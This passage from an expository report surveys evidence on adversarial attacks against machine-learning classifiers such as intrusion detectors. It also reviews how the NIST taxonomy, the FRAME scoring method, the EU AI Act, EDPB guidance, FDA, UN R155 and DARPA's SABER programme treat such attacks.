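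*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) emphasises that many models change over time, a point missing from earlier reviews. An attack designed for last month's model may fail against this month's. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining for the same reason. But retraining does not always protect a model much. Nasr and colleagues tested a retrained file classifier and found that attackers with several surrogate models could still fool it. File types probably change less than network traffic does, so this result may not fully apply to network intrusion detection.

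The claim that nobody has seen such an attack is weaker evidence than the argument about access, because the public record could look much the same whether computed attacks were absent or successful. If the model classifies an intrusion as harmless traffic, no alarm goes off. Investigators may discover the break-in months later through missing data or a ransom note, and by then they may no longer have the traffic they need to work out why the model missed it.

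The argument about access is easier to check, and whether it holds can change. Raff and colleagues observe that the attack on Cylance was possible because antivirus companies sell their products to home users, so anyone could study a copy. An intruder who can buy the victim's intrusion detection product could test traffic on it in private. Raff and colleagues also expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attackers will eventually target the model because it will be the easiest way in.

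Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and keeping those that work best. Such an attacker could produce adversarial examples in large numbers while still fitting the saying that real attackers do not compute gradients. An operator who dismisses adversarial examples because gradient attacks are impractical could therefore be vulnerable to an attack that only pads a few packets.

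More evidence would have to come from intrusions that organisations discover by other means. If they kept the traffic, they could run it through several models trained in different ways. Traffic tuned to one model would tend to fool that model more than the others, although the difference would be smaller for attacks that transfer well. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on forensic methods of this general kind. Such methods would have to distinguish deliberate changes from the natural variation that caused most of the phishing detector's mistakes.

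## How risk frameworks and laws describe the threat

Standards bodies and lawmakers have to act before anyone has counted the attacks, so they rely on laboratory results, product tests, a few recorded cases and their own judgement. Including evasion in an official list shows that experts consider it a danger, but adds no evidence about how often it happens.

### The NIST classification

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to attacks on AI for the American standards body NIST. They based this voluntary guidance on the research literature, conversations with experts and their own studies.

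They first separate predictive AI, which produces labels or numbers, from generative AI. They then classify attacks on predictive systems by timing, the harm the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and can control. The table shows where evasion and the privacy attacks fall.

| NIST category | Code | Harm | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 022 | Integrity | Alters inputs to the finished model |
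| Black-box evasion | 025 | Integrity | Does the same using only queries |
| Model extraction | 031 | Privacy | Learns the model's design or parameters |
| Reconstruction | 032 | Privacy | Recovers training data or typical examples of it |
| Membership inference | 033 | Privacy | Finds out whether a record was in the training data |
| Property inference | 034 | Privacy | Learns a general fact about the training data, such as the share of patients with a certain disease |

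NIST's term "privacy" covers what security engineers usually call confidentiality. A competitor who copies a hospital's classifier therefore commits a privacy attack in NIST's terms, even if no patient data leak. NIST's white-box attacker has the model's parameters and training data and knows about any defences, so the category includes adaptive attacks.

Kiribuchi and colleagues find the scheme hard to use because its categories overlap. Model poisoning, for example, has three codes, depending on the attacker's aim and the type of system. An organisation that recorded incidents by code could count the same attack more than once.

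The evidence behind the guide is uneven. Vassilev and colleagues write in their introduction that altered images have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers misread stop signs, but the known cases of this kind are researchers' tests. They later acknowledge that many of the attacks have been demonstrated only in research settings, and they describe the malware and spam-filter cases from MITRE ATLAS as research demonstrations too.

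Their clearest evidence of criminal activity comes from ID.me, a company that verified identities for American state agencies. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures or videos of other people. Many of the people behind them wanted unemployment benefits. Such counts are rare, but this one leaves out the attempts that ID.me missed. It also combines different kinds of attack, some of which, like the fake videos at the Chinese tax office, may not be adversarial examples in the strict sense.

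NIST corrected *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) in April 2025, according to the report's web page. In June, the agency flagged an error on a page of the index of attacks and plans to fix it in a later edition.

### What NIST concludes about defences

Vassilev and colleagues consider three defences against evasion promising: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification software tries to prove from the network's calculations that no allowed change to an input can alter the label. It takes a lot of computation, works poorly on large networks and supports only some of the operations that networks use. The other two methods usually reduce accuracy.

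Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a developer who cannot build a robust classifier should not expect a detector to solve the problem.

Differential privacy limits membership inference and reconstruction but does not protect the model from extraction. It can also fail to hide general facts about the training data. Organisations often choose weak guarantees to preserve accuracy. The 2020 United States census used a privacy parameter of 19.61. Under the basic guarantee, that value allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of about 330 million depending on whether one person's record is included. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. NIST therefore recommends measuring the leakage as well, for instance by planting artificial records in the training data and testing whether an attacker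 can detect them.

Many defences have no proof that they work and may fail against a new attack. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing systems before release, because testing can make an attack too difficult for many attackers. They add that organisations may need other safeguards when they trust a model with important decisions. They deliberately leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

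### How FRAME turns judgements into a score

An organisation making this decision may want a ranking of the attacks it faces. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a method that calculates one for people who know their system but not adversarial machine learning.

The user chooses an attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven ask how much harm various attacks would do, 18 ask what the attacker can reach and how well the system is protected, and four describe the system. FRAME converts the answers about harm and access to numbers between 0 and 1, then scores each attack in five steps:

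1. Multiply the scores for all the conditions the attack needs, such as access to the model's answers. Place the product on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 for the least feasible attack to 1 for the most feasible.
2. Estimate the success rate from published experiments, giving more weight to experiments on similar systems.
3. Multiply feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood. Do this separately for digital and physical attacks, then combine the two.
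4. Combine the harms into an impact between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply likelihood by impact and by 10.

Suppose the products in step 1 range from 0.005 to 0.5 and one attack has a product of 0.05. It lies halfway along the logarithmic scale, so its feasibility is 0.5. If its digital success rate is 80 percent, the digital likelihood is 0.4. With a physical likelihood of 0.1, the combined likelihood is

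1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.46.

If the attack does two kinds of harm, each rated 0.5, the impact is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the final score is 3.45. This calculation follows the written description of impact in *FRAME*, where more harms and worse harms raise the score. The printed formula lacks the initial "1 −", so more or worse harms would lower the score.

As Shapira and colleagues describe the scale in step 1, the easiest attack on a system always gets a feasibility of 1, even if the system is well protected. The scores are therefore better for ranking attacks on one system than for comparing two systems.

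### A scored example

One of the six systems that Shapira and colleagues tested ranks product reviews for an online shop. The attacker poses as a buyer, submits several versions of a review and checks which ones rank highest. This query attack received the highest score, 5.984. A transfer attack from a surrogate model trained on public reviews scored 5.593.

They then estimated how the scores would change if the shop used adversarial training and this reduced the success of evasion to 30 percent.

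| Attack | Original score | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion through queries | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion through a surrogate model | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system by measuring its delays | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system through a surrogate model | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Model extraction | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The new evasion scores are the old ones multiplied by 0.3. But the old scores already include a success rate, so the calculation counts success twice. If an attack succeeded half the time both before and after training, its score would fall by half even though the defence had no effect.

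Shapira and colleagues leave the score for model extraction unchanged because adversarial training does not protect against extraction. They do not consider that the training might make privacy attacks easier, as Song and colleagues found for membership inference and Waheed and colleagues suspected for extraction. An organisation that used FRAME to choose a defence would see the benefit of adversarial training but not this possible added risk.

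### Agreement among experts is not a record of attacks

To validate FRAME, Shapira and colleagues asked people who worked on each of the six systems to answer the questions and then judge the resulting list. They agreed with FRAME's choice of the main threats. Three experts in adversarial machine learning also discussed the results and completed a joint questionnaire, giving the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy.

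The experts saw FRAME's answers before giving their own, which may have influenced them. A stricter test would ask them to rank the attacks first and then compare the lists. Both tests measure agreement among informed people, and nobody compared the scores with real attacks.

The success rates come from academic papers, which ChatGPT-4o converted into database entries. The researchers checked 50 entries by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. Even accurate entries can overstate the risk if attacks were easier in the published experiments than they are in the real world. For the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, using the published success rates of sign attacks would make the physical part of the likelihood almost eight times too high.

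FRAME also has no term for how often somebody tries an attack. One shop might face ten dishonest reviewers a year and another ten thousand, but both would get the same score if they gave the same answers to the questions. The score estimates how well an attack would work and how much harm it would do if the chosen attacker tried it, so it cannot provide the share of attacked inputs, q, that Raff and colleagues' formula requires.

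### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks, model flaws and adversarial examples, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

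This definition is broad enough to cover both a blurry logo and a computed pattern, but Article 15 sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or required level of attacker knowledge. A provider could test the hospital's classifier against a weak transfer attack and claim success, while an inspector might expect a white-box test. Article 15 also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a dermatologist who has permission to submit images and alters them for money.

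The Act's preamble mentions adversarial attacks and membership inference as examples of threats. These examples reflect lawmakers' judgement about what could go wrong, and the preamble gives no figures on how common such attacks are.

Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has formally accepted, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, there was still no harmonised standard for Article 15. Without one, a provider has to choose and justify its own tests.

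The postponement became law through the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Many of the duties would otherwise have begun to apply six days later. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment software and some biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The hospital's classifier would probably fall under the later date if it needs outside approval as a medical device. An ordinary spam filter is not a high-risk system, even if spammers attack it often.

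### When a model contains personal data

European data protection law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that developers cannot assume a trained model is anonymous just because its parameters are numbers rather than readable records.

Under the Opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. They decide each case separately, and the Board gives no numerical threshold.

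The Board lists evidence that regulators can consider, including differential privacy and tests of resistance to membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction. The results of these tests can therefore affect whether data protection law applies to a model. The Opinion guides regulators but is not a new law. The Board based it on legal reasoning and technical knowledge of possible attacks, so it does not show how many models leak data in use.

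The two sets of rules could conflict for a hospital. If it used adversarial training to satisfy Article 15, and membership inference then became more accurate, the hospital would have a more robust model but a weaker claim that the model is anonymous. The regulator could take the more accurate inference into account as evidence, but it would not be conclusive, because knowing that a scan was in the training data is different from extracting the scan.

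None of these texts specifically addresses a defence that increases both robustness and leakage. Vassilev and colleagues discuss trade-offs between robustness and accuracy, robustness and fairness, and privacy and fairness, but not between robustness and privacy. They do recommend measuring all the relevant properties together whenever someone proposes a defence. The closest legal rule is Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers to consider how their measures for meeting the Act's requirements affect each other and to find an appropriate balance. The hospital would therefore have reason to test privacy before and after adversarial training, although the Act does not specify how much leakage to accept in return for robustness.

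### Medical devices, cars and weapons

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists evasion, data poisoning, model inversion, model stealing and data leakage among the threats to AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their security controls and tests address these risks. Suitable tests include feeding the device malformed inputs and trying to break into it. FDA guidance is not binding, and the draft may change. However, a separate US law requires makers of connected medical devices to submit plans for finding and fixing security weaknesses.

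The FDA's approach helps the hospital because it considers the model and the device together. A manufacturer that shows its classifier resists faint pixel changes would still have to explain who can write to the image archive. The draft does not require a specific level of robust accuracy, so two manufacturers could justify very different tests.

UN Regulation 155 has more legal force but less detail about AI. Countries that apply it approve a new type of vehicle only if the manufacturer has a system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout the vehicle's life. The EU has applied the rule to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use this approval system.

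The regulation's list of threats includes tampering with what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet near a sensor in the gearbox, but does not name adversarial examples. A manufacturer could treat stickers on a stop sign as a similar threat, though the comparison is imperfect because the sign is outside the car and the camera works correctly. Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. The Act as adopted in 2024 left them under their own approval rules and required the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when updating those rules.

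However, Regulation 155 could provide some of the missing evidence on how often attacks occur, because it requires manufacturers to monitor attacks on their vehicles and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. Like incident databases, these reports will omit altered signs that nobody notices.

Military systems face enemies with more money and stronger reasons to attack. In 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) because the military had no established way to test the security of its AI systems under operational conditions. DARPA aims to build a team that attacks these systems as an enemy might, combining adversarial examples with hacking, electronic warfare and physical changes to the surroundings.

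SABER is a research programme and places no duties on manufacturers. Its description gives aims rather than success rates, so it shows what military planners worry about. The tests could provide stronger evidence, because the team can examine a whole system and find out why it failed. They could show, for instance, whether tyres on a parked bomber confuse a missile that recognises targets by camera. The military may well keep such results secret, since publishing a weakness would also help the enemy.
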